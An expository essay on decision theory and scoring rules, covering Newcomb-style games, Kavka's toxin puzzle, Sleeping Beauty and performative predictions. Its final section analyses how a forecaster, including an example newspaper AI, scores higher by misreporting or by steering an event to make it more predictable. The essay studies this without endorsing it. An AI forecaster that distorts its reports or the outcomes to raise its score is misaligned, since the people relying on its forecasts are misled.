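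For a follower of CDT, the envelope is already full or empty. Reporting 0.7 earns 9 cents more than reporting 1 in either case, so the follower of CDT gives the honest report. A follower of EDT treats the report as evidence about the envelope. It expects

- 0.7 + qb from reporting 1, and
- 0.79 + (1 − q)b from reporting 0.7.

It therefore reports 1 when (2q − 1)b exceeds 0.09. For a bonus of 20 cents, q must exceed 0.725. The threshold follows the same formula as in Newcomb's problem, with 9 cents as the small prize and 20 cents as the large one. If the bonus is below 9 cents, a follower of EDT gives the honest report even to a perfect predictor.

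A follower of FDT reports 1 under the same condition, provided that Omega predicts the report by running or analysing the agent's decision procedure. If Omega bases its prediction on something unrelated to that procedure, such as the agent's birthplace, FDT agrees with CDT and recommends the honest report.

Suppose the envelope is transparent and Omega fills it when it expects the agent to report 1 on seeing the money. EDT then agrees with CDT and recommends reporting 0.7, just as the two theories agree about the transparent boxes. FDT still compares policies. Reporting 1 whenever the money is there is worth 0.79 + q(b − 0.09) on average, and always reporting honestly is worth 0.79 + (1 − q)b. With a bonus of 20 cents, the first policy is better once q exceeds about 0.645. Above that value, the FDT agent gives a false report when it sees the money, even though it could report truthfully and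 still keep the money.

CDT, whose followers leave Newcomb's problem with a thousand dollars, is also the theory whose followers always tell the truth in this game. A follower of CDT who could bind itself before Omega made its prediction would commit to reporting 1 whenever EDT recommends doing so, so its truthfulness doesn't come from valuing honesty. In all these versions, the agent's credence in rain stays at 0.7. The bonus changes what the agent says, and the agent can collect it without deceiving itself.

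### Kavka's toxin puzzle

A payment for a state of mind is harder to collect. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

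The money on offer is harder to earn than it looks. By the time you have to decide whether to drink, the money has already arrived or not, and drinking would only make you ill for a day, so you expect not to drink. But if you expect not to drink, you don't intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because with that plan you never really intend to drink.

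Kavka's contract also forbids the usual ways of binding yourself to drink, such as promising someone that you will, signing over your wealth to a political party you detest if you don't, or hiring a killer to punish a change of mind. It forbids hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts as well. There is also no sign that earlier winners got the money only if they drank.

Kavka thinks the intention is hard to form because intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands you give yourself, you could simply issue one at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*, and only a reason to drink can produce the intention. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

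Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, shows how little a calculation helps. He values the illness at −$100,000 and supposes that you must state your intention to a lie detector, which recognises 80% of lies and 90% of true statements. Intending to drink and saying so is worth $800,000 on average. Without the intention, your best option is to lie about having it, which is worth $200,000 on average. Wapner concludes that intending to drink is the better option but that a rational person can't take it. His model subtracts the full $100,000 for everyone who intends to drink, although Kavka's billionaire lets people change their minds. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and later decided not to would average $900,000.

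If the detector correctly identifies lies and true statements with the same probability a, intending is worth more when (2a − 1) times the prize exceeds the cost of the illness. With Wapner's prize and cost, an accuracy above 0.55 is enough. The same inequality applies in the envelope game, but there the agent only has to choose to say "1", whereas it can't form an intention simply by choosing to have it.

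The hitchhiker in the desert faced a similar difficulty, and an agent that follows FDT may be able to win the billionaire's million the same way it gets the lift. If the scanner detects at midnight what the agent's decision procedure will output the next afternoon, an agent whose procedure outputs "don't drink" won't get the money. FDT therefore recommends drinking, and an agent that knows it will follow this recommendation can intend to drink.

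David Gauthier also defended drinking, but without appealing to prediction. He argued that the rational act tomorrow is whichever makes your life go best among the acts compatible with the commitment you sincerely made tonight. Much of *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) is a critique of this answer and of another by Edward McClennen. Kavka's own story gives one reason to resist Gauthier's answer. The billionaire explicitly says that you may change your mind, so a person who drinks is honouring a commitment that nobody else wants them to keep.

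### The best falsehood and the worst truth

In a LessWrong thought experiment called the problem of optimal false information, you don't have to form the required state of mind yourself. Omega offers you two boxes and will kill you if you refuse to choose one. The white box contains a fact you don't know, with enough evidence for you to verify it within a month, and the fact won't mislead you about anything else. The black box contains a falsehood you would normally reject and a machine that will make you believe it completely and explain away whatever conflicts with it. Omega has chosen the fact that will do you the most long-term harm of any such fact, and the falsehood that will do you the most long-term good.

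Most of the readers who answered chose the falsehood, and a simple argument supports that choice. Some false beliefs are harmless, such as the belief that a certain twenty-digit number is prime. The best falsehood can't be worse for you than that one. Similarly, some truths make no difference to you, and the worst truth can't be better than those. The black box is therefore at least as good as the white one, and probably much better.

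A few readers objected that they value truth for its own sake. Omega already accounts for this, because it measures the harm and the good by what you care about. For someone who wants only true beliefs, the black box might contain a list of a hundred statements, all presented as true, of which one trivial statement is false. This person would still end up with more true beliefs than before. The white box might contain a fascinating problem that they will spend the rest of their life failing to solve. A more serious worry is whether "what you care about" means your present values or the ones you will have after the machine has changed you. The argument works if Omega uses your present values.

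Yudkowsky and Soares criticized EDT because its followers would sometimes pay not to learn something. In this game, followers of every theory would do so, because Omega chose the fact for the damage it does. They would also agree about the boxes, because although Omega has predicted what each belief would lead to, the contents don't depend on a prediction of which box you take.

Opening the black box is an ordinary act, and the machine then produces the belief. The game is therefore a good test of whether it can be sensible to *cause* oneself to believe something for a reward, though not of whether anybody can simply believe it for a reward. Causing the belief seems sensible if it is harmless and the reward is large enough.

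### Reasons of the wrong kind

The Omega described earlier pays $100 to anyone who is certain of rain. Is the $100 a reason to be certain, or only a reason to make oneself certain? Leary (2021) sets out a general version of this question in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*. A *right-kind reason* for an attitude bears on whether the attitude fits its object. Your boss's intelligence is a right-kind reason to admire her. A *wrong-kind reason* bears on whether the attitude would be useful or harmful to have. If admiring your boss would get you promoted, that seems to count in favour of admiring her, but it doesn't make her any more admirable. Dark clouds are a right-kind reason to believe that it will rain, and Omega's $100 is a wrong-kind one.

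*Pragmatists* hold that benefits can be genuine reasons for belief, so if believing in an afterlife would cure your fear of death, that is a reason to believe in it. *Anti-pragmatists* reply that the cure is only a reason to want the belief, or to bring it about if you can, and that only considerations connected with truth and error are reasons for the belief itself.

Pragmatists disagree about what evidence contributes. Some think only practical reasons have real authority, and compare the rules of evidence to the rules of chess, which matter only to someone who has a reason to play. Others accept both practical and evidential reasons. Some of them think the two combine into a single verdict about what to believe, so a large enough prize can outweigh strong evidence. The rest think there are two separate verdicts and no common scale for comparing them.

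One argument for anti-pragmatism is that people respond differently to the two kinds of reason. Someone who sees the clouds comes to expect rain without effort, while someone who hears about the $100 may want to expect it and still be unable to. Leary mentions a version of this point from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who treats the ease of responding to a reason as one mark of the right kind of reason. A pragmatist can answer that we often have reasons we find hard to act on, just as a person with a fear of flying may have excellent reasons to board the plane.

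The dispute makes only a limited difference to the games. Both sides can advise an agent to take a pill that would make it certain of rain, if the pill is harmless and the $100 is worth having. They disagree about an agent that has no pill and remains 0.7 confident of rain. A pragmatist can say that this agent has failed to do something it had good reason to do, though it may have been unable to. An anti-pragmatist says that it has made no mistake.

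A pragmatist also doesn't have to claim that the $100 makes certainty justified in the sense that evidence does. Leary separates her question from the question of whether practical stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. Her example is Hannah, who remembers that her bank has opened on a Saturday before and decides to pay in a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today. Some philosophers say that if nothing depends on it, Hannah knows the bank will be open, but if she would lose her home by being wrong, she doesn't know it. Leary argues that the risk is just a wrong-kind reason against the belief, in the same way that the fact that a bear will attack you if you fear it is a wrong-kind reason against fear. On that view, Omega's money might be a real reason to be certain of rain while the evidence still supports only 0.7.

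### Whether belief can be chosen

Kavka ends his paper by comparing intentions with beliefs. He says that evidence limits what we can believe just as reasons for acting limit what we can intend, and that wanting to have the belief or intention isn't enough. This seems right when Omega offers $100 for believing that it will rain. But people can often change a belief indirectly, by changing the evidence they have. Someone who wants the $100 could read only the forecasts that predict rain, though they would have to forget why they chose them. It is easier when the belief is about something the person controls. If Omega pays for certainty that the kitchen light is on, the person can earn the money by switching it on. The constraint is also weaker for beliefs that help to make themselves true, such as a performer's confidence that she will do well.

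Scoring rules also matter when nobody has to report anything. Suppose Omega reads the agent's credence and applies the quadratic score to it. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents if it keeps that credence and less if it changes to any other. It therefore has no reason to want a different credence, provided that the forecast doesn't influence the event, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If Omega adds a bonus of 20 cents for certainty, the agent has a reason to take a pill that would make it certain, because it expects 90 cents from doing so.

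Unlike a false report, the pill distorts the agent's other decisions. An agent that only *says* it is certain of rain can still plan its day around a 30% chance of sunshine, but one that *is* certain would bet everything it owns on rain to win a cent. It would also refuse an antidote, because by its new credence it expects $1.20 from staying certain and only 91 cents from going back to 0.7.

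## When a predictor selects the bet or repeats the question

An agent's bets can reveal what it believes without anyone asking it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.7 gains on average by buying the ticket for less than 70 cents or selling it for more, so the price at which it switches from buying to selling reveals its credence. Some writers even define a degree of belief as a disposition to bet. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, need only the weaker claim that, other things being equal, someone who is 50% sure of something may rationally accept a bet on it that returns at least twice the stake.

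The phrase "other things being equal" means that the agent must value money in proportion to its amount, and the stake must be the same whether or not the event happens. It also means that neither the offer of the bet nor the agent's decision to accept it can be evidence about the event. A predictor can violate these conditions by choosing which bets to offer or by filling boxes according to what it expects the agent to buy. An experimenter can violate them without predicting anything, by asking the same question more often after one outcome than after the other.

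### Omega and Omicron

*Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) begins with a bet offered by an ordinary stranger. You give each of two candidates an even chance of winning tomorrow's election. The stranger offers to pay you $20 if the first candidate wins, and in return you would pay him $10 if the second wins. By your credence, the bet is worth $5 to you, but he may have picked it because he knows something you don't.

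Suppose that half the people who might offer you the bet know who will win and approach you only when you would lose, while the other half would approach you anyway. You are then twice as likely to get the offer if the second candidate is going to win than if the first is. Your credence that the first candidate will win should therefore fall to 1/3, which makes the bet's expected value zero. Overreacting is also a mistake because, as Rischel points out, someone who adopts a stranger's odds because of a five-cent bet is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool.

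The usual rule, as given on LessWrong's page on betting, is to either accept a proposed bet or update your beliefs until the bet is no longer profitable. The page lists Rischel's next case as a theoretical exception. Two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, can both predict the election and your response to any bet. Omega mainly wants your money, so it searches for bets you would lose and offers you the best one it expects you to take. Omicron mainly wants you to have false beliefs about the election, so it searches for bets you would win but that it expects you to refuse because you will take the offer as evidence for the wrong candidate. One of them offers you the bet on the first candidate, and you can't tell which of the two is offering it.

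If you would take such a bet, the offer probably came from Omega, and you will lose. If you would instead refuse and become more confident in the second candidate, it probably came from Omicron, and the first candidate will win. Rischel concludes that you should neither take the bet nor update, which leaves you thinking that the bet is very good but not wanting it.

One reader replied that this can't happen if the predictors are good enough. Omega approaches only people who will take the bet, and Omicron approaches only people who will update, so someone who would do neither gets no offer. Another reader thought ordinary updating could handle the problem if you also update your beliefs about who is making the offer.

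To see how these replies fit together, suppose you are equally likely to meet either being and each predicts your response correctly 90% of the time.

- People who take the bet are dealing with Omega nine times out of ten, so they lose $7 on average.
- People who refuse and switch to the second candidate are dealing with Omicron nine times out of ten, and they are wrong that often.
- People who refuse and keep their credence at 0.5 receive an offer only when one of the beings makes a mistake. The two make mistakes equally often, so 0.5 is the right credence.

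So someone who neither takes the bet nor updates has an accurate belief, and given that belief the bet is worth $5. Refusing still makes sense under EDT, because taking the bet would be strong evidence that it came from Omega. A follower of CDT treats the source of the offer as settled and expects to gain $5 by taking the bet. But once they are sure they will take it, they should conclude that it probably came from Omega, and then they want to refuse.

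A third reader objected that you might simulate Omega and Omicron while they simulate you, so they would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do in general. But they only need to predict people correctly most of the time, which doesn't require a general solution.

Real bookmakers face a milder version of the problem. Another reader, gwern, described how bookmakers worry about losing to well-informed gamblers but also want to learn from their bets, so they let these gamblers bet only small amounts and then adjust the odds. Unlike Rischel's agent, a bookmaker can accept a small loss to get information.

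### A seller who predicts the purchase

The same instability can cost a follower of CDT money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and buyer and seller both believe her predictions are 75% accurate.

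The box that the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. On average it contains 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, so the buyer loses 25 cents. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT, as usually understood, uses the buyer's credences from before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box or the second, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. He thinks the first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least 50 cents, so CDT recommends buying a box.

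Both valuations are correct given their credences. Paying $1 for a chance at $3 normally reveals a credence of at least 1/3 that the money is there. This buyer's credence is at least 1/2 before he chooses but 1/4 afterwards, so once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the purchase was bad.

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that the box was already empty when they chose, but this buyer could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes, and he expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although declining both offers would have cost him nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a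 *Dutch book*, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

### Whether deliberation or a coin protects the buyer

Schwarz, who defends CDT, rejects this account of what it recommends. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he says that CDT recommends an option only if it has the highest expected value by the agent's credences *at the time of choice*. As the buyer leans towards either box, he becomes more confident that the seller foresaw this, and the other box starts to look better. Deciding to buy nothing isn't stable either, because he would then think each box at least 75% likely to be full.

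The buyer should therefore remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't predict which box the buyer will pick, that box has an even chance of being full, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average. He has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

This defence works only if the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, but the game stipulates that she is right 75% of the time. Schwarz accepts that if she can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that no option is then rationally permitted or forbidden. His version of CDT never recommends the losing purchase, but it gives no clear answer about what to do instead.

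Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a buyer who follows ordinary CDT can't rely on an unpredictable coin toss to protect him from the seller. Under ordinary CDT, a coin toss is never strictly better than both of the options it chooses between. A buyer who finds the boxes equally attractive may toss a coin, but he may also take whichever comes first in the alphabet, and then the seller can exploit him. She can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. Tossing the coin would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so under CDT he shouldn't toss it, which leaves him in the original game.

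The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box that she expects the buyer to leave. A follower of CDT values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains 94.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is itself a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, its choice is fully predictable.

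CDT could instead evaluate whole policies. On Monday, "buy nothing" beats "pay 20 cents" whatever the seller predicted, so an agent that follows the policy it would have chosen on Monday avoids the certain loss. It would still buy a box in the simpler game, where there is only one decision. Another problem is that an earlier, unrelated decision can change what the agent does. Suppose someone decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, Omega scans their brain on Friday, and they face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If they follow the policy they would have chosen at their first decision, they take one box, because that decision came before the scan, whereas they would take both boxes if they had no decision to make on Thursday.

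Another repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, so the buyer declines both. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that option dominates. The seller's game is therefore a strong objection to ordinary CDT, but it doesn't show that anyone should take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

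Schwarz is more troubled by a game from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has already predicted both decisions and put nothing in the box it predicted the player would end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. CDT recommends swapping whichever box the player took, so its followers lose $60 if the predictor is right, while followers of EDT keep their first box and lose nothing. Schwarz replies that the box a follower of CDT takes first contains the debt, so swapping saves $40. He sees this as Newcomb's problem again, with the predictor giving followers of CDT the worse boxes.

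### Sleeping Beauty's best report

In the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time, they ask how confident she is that the coin landed heads. *Halfers*, such as David Lewis, answer 1/2, often because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin since. *Thirders*, such as Adam Elga, answer 1/3, often because only a third of the wakings would follow heads over many repetitions.

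Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, apply the quadratic score to her answers. Let r be her report for heads, which will be the same at every waking because she can't tell them apart. Her squared error at a waking is (1 − r)² after heads and r² after tails. If the errors are added up over all her wakings, the expected total is

½(1 − r)² + ½(r² + r²).

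This is lowest at r = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. A report of 1/2 gives 3/8. If the errors are instead averaged over the wakings in each experiment, the expected value is

½(1 − r)² + ½r².

This is lowest at r = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, compared with 5/18 for a report of 1/3.

An expected payment of this kind determines only the best plan from Sunday's point of view, not a single honest answer. What Beauty reports on waking depends on both her credence and her decision theory. Suppose Omega pays a dollar minus the squared error at each waking. Under CDT, she considers only the payment for her present report, because that report doesn't cause the other one. Under EDT, she also counts the payment for the other waking after tails, whether past or future, because she expects to give the same report both times. Omega can pay the average across wakings instead of the total by halving each payment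 after tails.

| Beauty's theory and credence in heads | Her report if Omega pays in full at each waking | Her report if Omega halves the payments after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| CDT, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT, 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| EDT, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Best plan on Sunday | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For example, a halfer who follows EDT gives heads and tails equal weight but expects two payments after tails, so she reports 1/3 when Omega pays in full. A thirder who follows EDT counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in the payments, and reports 1/5. Under each scheme, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT give the same optimal report. Omega therefore can't learn Beauty's credence from her report without knowing how she makes decisions. The score for a single waking is strictly proper, but that doesn't make honesty the best policy when the number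 or size of the payments depends on the coin.

### Betting odds without the matching credence

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has used bets to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her an even bet of £15 on tails. At each waking, he offers an even bet of £10 on heads. He sleeps and wakes on the same schedule, with the same drug, so he knows no more than she does. If she accepts every bet, she loses £5 however the coin lands. After heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and after tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She can avoid this loss by demanding winnings of £20 for each £10 she risks on heads, the odds that normally go with a credence of 1/3.

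Bradley and Leitgeb agree that she should insist on these odds but deny that they reveal her credence. In one of their examples, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers you a bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, somebody has swapped both your money and his for perfect forgeries. You can lose real money but win only forgeries, so you should refuse the bet at any odds. But the offer looks the same in both cases, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

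Bradley and Leitgeb then describe someone who seems to receive two even bets on heads in a row. After tails both are real, but after heads one of them is a hallucination. Each apparent bet has a 1/2 chance of being real and losing, a 1/4 chance of being real and winning, and a 1/4 chance of being imaginary, so it loses a quarter of the stake on average. This person should bet like a thirder while remaining 50% confident of heads. They think Beauty is in the same position, except that after heads she sleeps through the second bet instead of imagining it.

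Their examples show that Hitchcock's odds don't by themselves establish a credence of 1/3, but the comparison with Beauty doesn't establish 1/2 either. The person who hallucinates has two experiences of receiving an offer whichever way the coin lands, while Beauty has one after heads and two after tails, and thirders think this difference is what should change her credence. *Bayesian Beauty* argues more broadly that halfers who refuse to bet at their own credences give us reason to doubt that credences can generally be read as betting odds.

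LessWrong's wiki advised Beauty to act as if the probability of heads were 1/2 when her bets pay once per experiment, and 1/3 when they pay once per waking. *Beauty and the Bets*, which defends a halfer position, rejects the suggestion that the right probability depends on the betting scheme. It argues that halfers and thirders can both work out the correct odds, which are the same for both.

### Whether the two schemes dissolve the dispute

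Kierland and Monton go further than separating the credence from the best report, because they think Beauty may rationally have either credence, depending on whether she wants to minimize her total or average inaccuracy. One can defend minimizing the total by saying that every waking matters, so two mistaken opinions are worse than one. Someone who prefers the average can say that Beauty should care only about the opinion she has now. She doesn't know which waking this is, so her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over possible wakings.

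The argument for averaging assumes part of what is in dispute. To estimate the inaccuracy of her present opinion, Beauty has to decide how likely it is that this waking follows heads. Kierland and Monton's average gives heads a weight of 1/2, as a halfer would. A thirder who cares only about her present opinion gives heads a weight of 1/3, and her expected error is then lowest at 1/3. So caring only about the present doesn't settle which credence she should have.

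*Sleeping Beauty*, a post from February 2025, extends Kierland and Monton's result to every strictly proper scoring rule and then considers repeated experiments. If Beauty goes through the experiment twice and averages over all the wakings together, the best report is 5/12. The best report approaches 1/3 as the number of experiments grows, although each coin toss is still fair. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* challenges Kierland and Monton's neutrality more directly, arguing that the halfer's answer is dominated in average accuracy while the thirder's isn't.

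Kierland and Monton don't allow a free choice of aim in every case. Suppose God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth if the coin lands tails. Many thirders feel they must answer 1/3 here too, and with 999 duplicates the same reasoning would make her credence in heads 1/1000. Kierland and Monton think the right answer is 1/2, because Beauty has no epistemic duty to care about other people's errors.

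The dispute is not only about how to combine errors from different wakings, because it continues after the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. There is then only one opinion to score, and minimizing the total error and minimizing the average both give a credence in heads of 1/2, as does Elga. But Lewis, who starts from 1/2 and treats "it is Monday" as ordinary evidence, says that her credence should now rise to 2/3. Kierland and Monton find this implausible and reply that ordinary updating is sometimes inappropriate for beliefs about what day it is.

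## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of tomorrow's weather partly because no forecast can change the weather. Other forecasts do change the events they describe. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) starts with the Biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. His prediction led the inhabitants to repent, which saved the city.

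LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a prophecy as self-fulfilling if making it makes the event more likely, and self-refuting if making it makes the event less likely. Jonah's prophecy was self-refuting by this definition. Both kinds occur in everyday statistics. In one example from *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, predicting that someone is at high risk of unemployment can help to keep them out of work. In another, predicting that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can mislead the staff who decide on treatment. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts *performative*, a term they took up after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

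### Reports that stay true once made

Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported r. For rain, f(r) is the same for every r. A *fixed point* is a report for which f(r) = r, so a forecaster who gives it still believes it afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, and they assume the forecaster knows f but the person paying for the forecast doesn't.

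A listener who hears a fixed point of 70% can plan for a 70% chance. If forecasters instead reported what they believed before they spoke, that number might be wrong by the time anyone acted on it, and a listener who doesn't know f couldn't correct it.

If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, and if its slope is also always between -1 and 1, it has exactly one. If f has a jump, a forecaster may have no honest forecast to give. Suppose the people of Nineveh repent only if they hear that the chance of destruction is 50% or more, and that repentance cuts the chance from 90% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

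There can also be several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which equals r at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the AI reports 0.5, the probability is 0.476, so the report was slightly too high. If it reports 0.7, the probability is 0.718, so the report was slightly too low. The AI can honestly announce that the bank is probably safe, that it is in some danger or that it will almost certainly face a run, and whichever of the three it chooses will be accurate.

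Oesterheld and colleagues call every fixed point self-fulfilling, which is broader than the ordinary meaning. Their paper grew out of a 2022 blog post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A reader of the post objected that a correct forecast of sunrise doesn't fulfil itself, because the sun would have risen anyway. The reply accepted this and suggested that the ordinary meaning may require at least two fixed points.

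### Why 0.8 earns more than 0.7

Suppose a pollster reports the probability that a candidate will win, and a confident forecast encourages the candidate's supporters to vote. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point:

f(r) = 0.7 + 0.25(r − 0.7).

The only fixed point is 0.7. Omega pays the quadratic score in dollars. The expected payment has the same form as for rain, except that q, the probability after the report, now depends on r:

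1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty that even an honest forecaster receives when the outcome is uncertain. It is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

| Report | Probability after the report | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.790 |
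| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.199 | 0.006 | 0.795 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.023 | 0.790 |
| 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.174 | 0.051 | 0.775 |

Reporting 0.8 makes the forecast less accurate but the election more predictable, and the pollster gains more from the predictability than it loses in accuracy. If the pollster adds d to the honest report, its expected score is 0.79 + 0.1d − 0.5d², which is highest at d = 0.1. The gain is proportional to d and the loss to d², so any small enough exaggeration raises the expected score in this example.

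The blog post explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster with a trader, and the comparison can be made exact for the quadratic score. Reporting r pays the same as owning one ticket worth $1 if the candidate loses and buying 2r tickets worth $1 if the candidate wins, at prices that rise steadily from zero to r. A pollster that reports 0.7 holds 1.4 tickets on a win and one on a loss, so it already wants the candidate to win. Raising the report to 0.8 means buying another 0.2 of a win ticket for 15 cents. At the new probability of 0.725, this is worth only 14.5 cents, so the pollster loses half a cent. But the purchase also raises the chance of a win by 2.5 points, which adds one cent to the value of the tickets it already held.

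If confident forecasts instead make supporters stay at home, the pollster should understate the probability of a win. With f(r) = 0.7 − 0.25(r − 0.7), the best report is about 0.667, which raises that probability to about 0.708. The misreport again makes the outcome more certain.

### Whether another scoring rule would help

The problem extends beyond the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an f whose only fixed point is p but for which some other report scores higher.

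The argument starts with the case f(r) = r, where every report comes true exactly, so every report is honest and earns G(r), the expected payment for an honest report. Because the graph of G bends upwards, some other report must earn more than reporting the chosen probability. If the influence is then weakened very slightly, so that f(r) is always a little closer to the chosen probability than r is, the chosen probability becomes the only fixed point. The expected payments hardly change, so the other report still earns more.

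So no scoring rule makes honesty the uniquely best report for every f. A rule that isn't strictly proper fails even for rain, which the forecast doesn't affect, and a strictly proper rule fails for some event that the forecast can affect.

This leaves open whether the failures are rare. The expected payment for a report is G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r), and if the best report is neither 0 nor 1, the slope of this expression must be zero there. That gives

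r − f(r) = f′(r) G′(r) / G″(r),

where G″ measures how sharply the graph of G bends. An honest report makes the left side zero, so either f must be flat at that point or G must be at its lowest point, which for the quadratic score is at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if one draws a smooth f at random, from a distribution that gives no exact value or slope a positive probability, the chance of such a coincidence is zero. The best report is then almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

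A fixed point of 0.5 doesn't guarantee honesty under the quadratic score either. If f is a straight line through that point with a slope of 0.6, reporting 0.5 scores 0.75, but reporting 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and scores 0.8 on average.

"Almost never" refers to exact honesty, so a forecast that was off by one part in a million would not count as honest. In practice, the size of the error matters more.

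### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues limit the error by how strongly the report influences the event. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most

|f′(r)| × |r − ½|.

In the pollster's case this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the gap between 0.8 and 0.725. If the slope of f never exceeds some number L below 1, dividing the bound by 1 − L gives a limit on the distance from the fixed point. Here that limit is 0.075/0.75 = 0.1, which is exactly the distance from 0.7 to 0.8.

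Since r is always within ½ of ½, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. A forecaster with little influence can therefore be only slightly dishonest. But the error grows quickly with influence. If the pollster's slope were 0.375 instead of 0.25, its best report would be 1, even though the candidate's chance of winning would then be only about 0.81.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. With the original slope of 0.25, the logarithmic score makes the pollster report about 0.77 when the probability is about 0.72, which reduces the error from 7.5 points to a little over five. As with rain, the pollster never reports 1 while it has any doubt. Rules designed to reduce the error can shrink it further when there are only two outcomes.

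A nearly accurate forecast can still be very far from the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where the event's probability, f(r), depends on the report r. It rises from 0.024 at r = 0 to its only fixed point at 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher reports. Under the quadratic score, the honest report of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.84, while a report of 0 makes the event's probability 0.024 and has an expected score of 0.976. A listener who relied on the report of 0 would be wrong by only 2.4 percentage points. The main concern is that the forecaster has made a likely event very unlikely in order to get a higher score.

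Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the quadratic score. For yes-or-no events whose probability depended linearly on the report, the largest errors matched their bound for slopes up to 0.5. Above 0.5 the errors shrank, because f was then close to making every report accurate.

They next generated 1,000 random cases with five possible outcomes and kept the 948 in which the computer found the best report within two minutes. They measured inaccuracy as the square root of the summed squared differences between the five reported probabilities and the five true ones. The average was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. A quarter of the cases were below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. The best reports were on average 0.152 from the fixed point, measured the same way.

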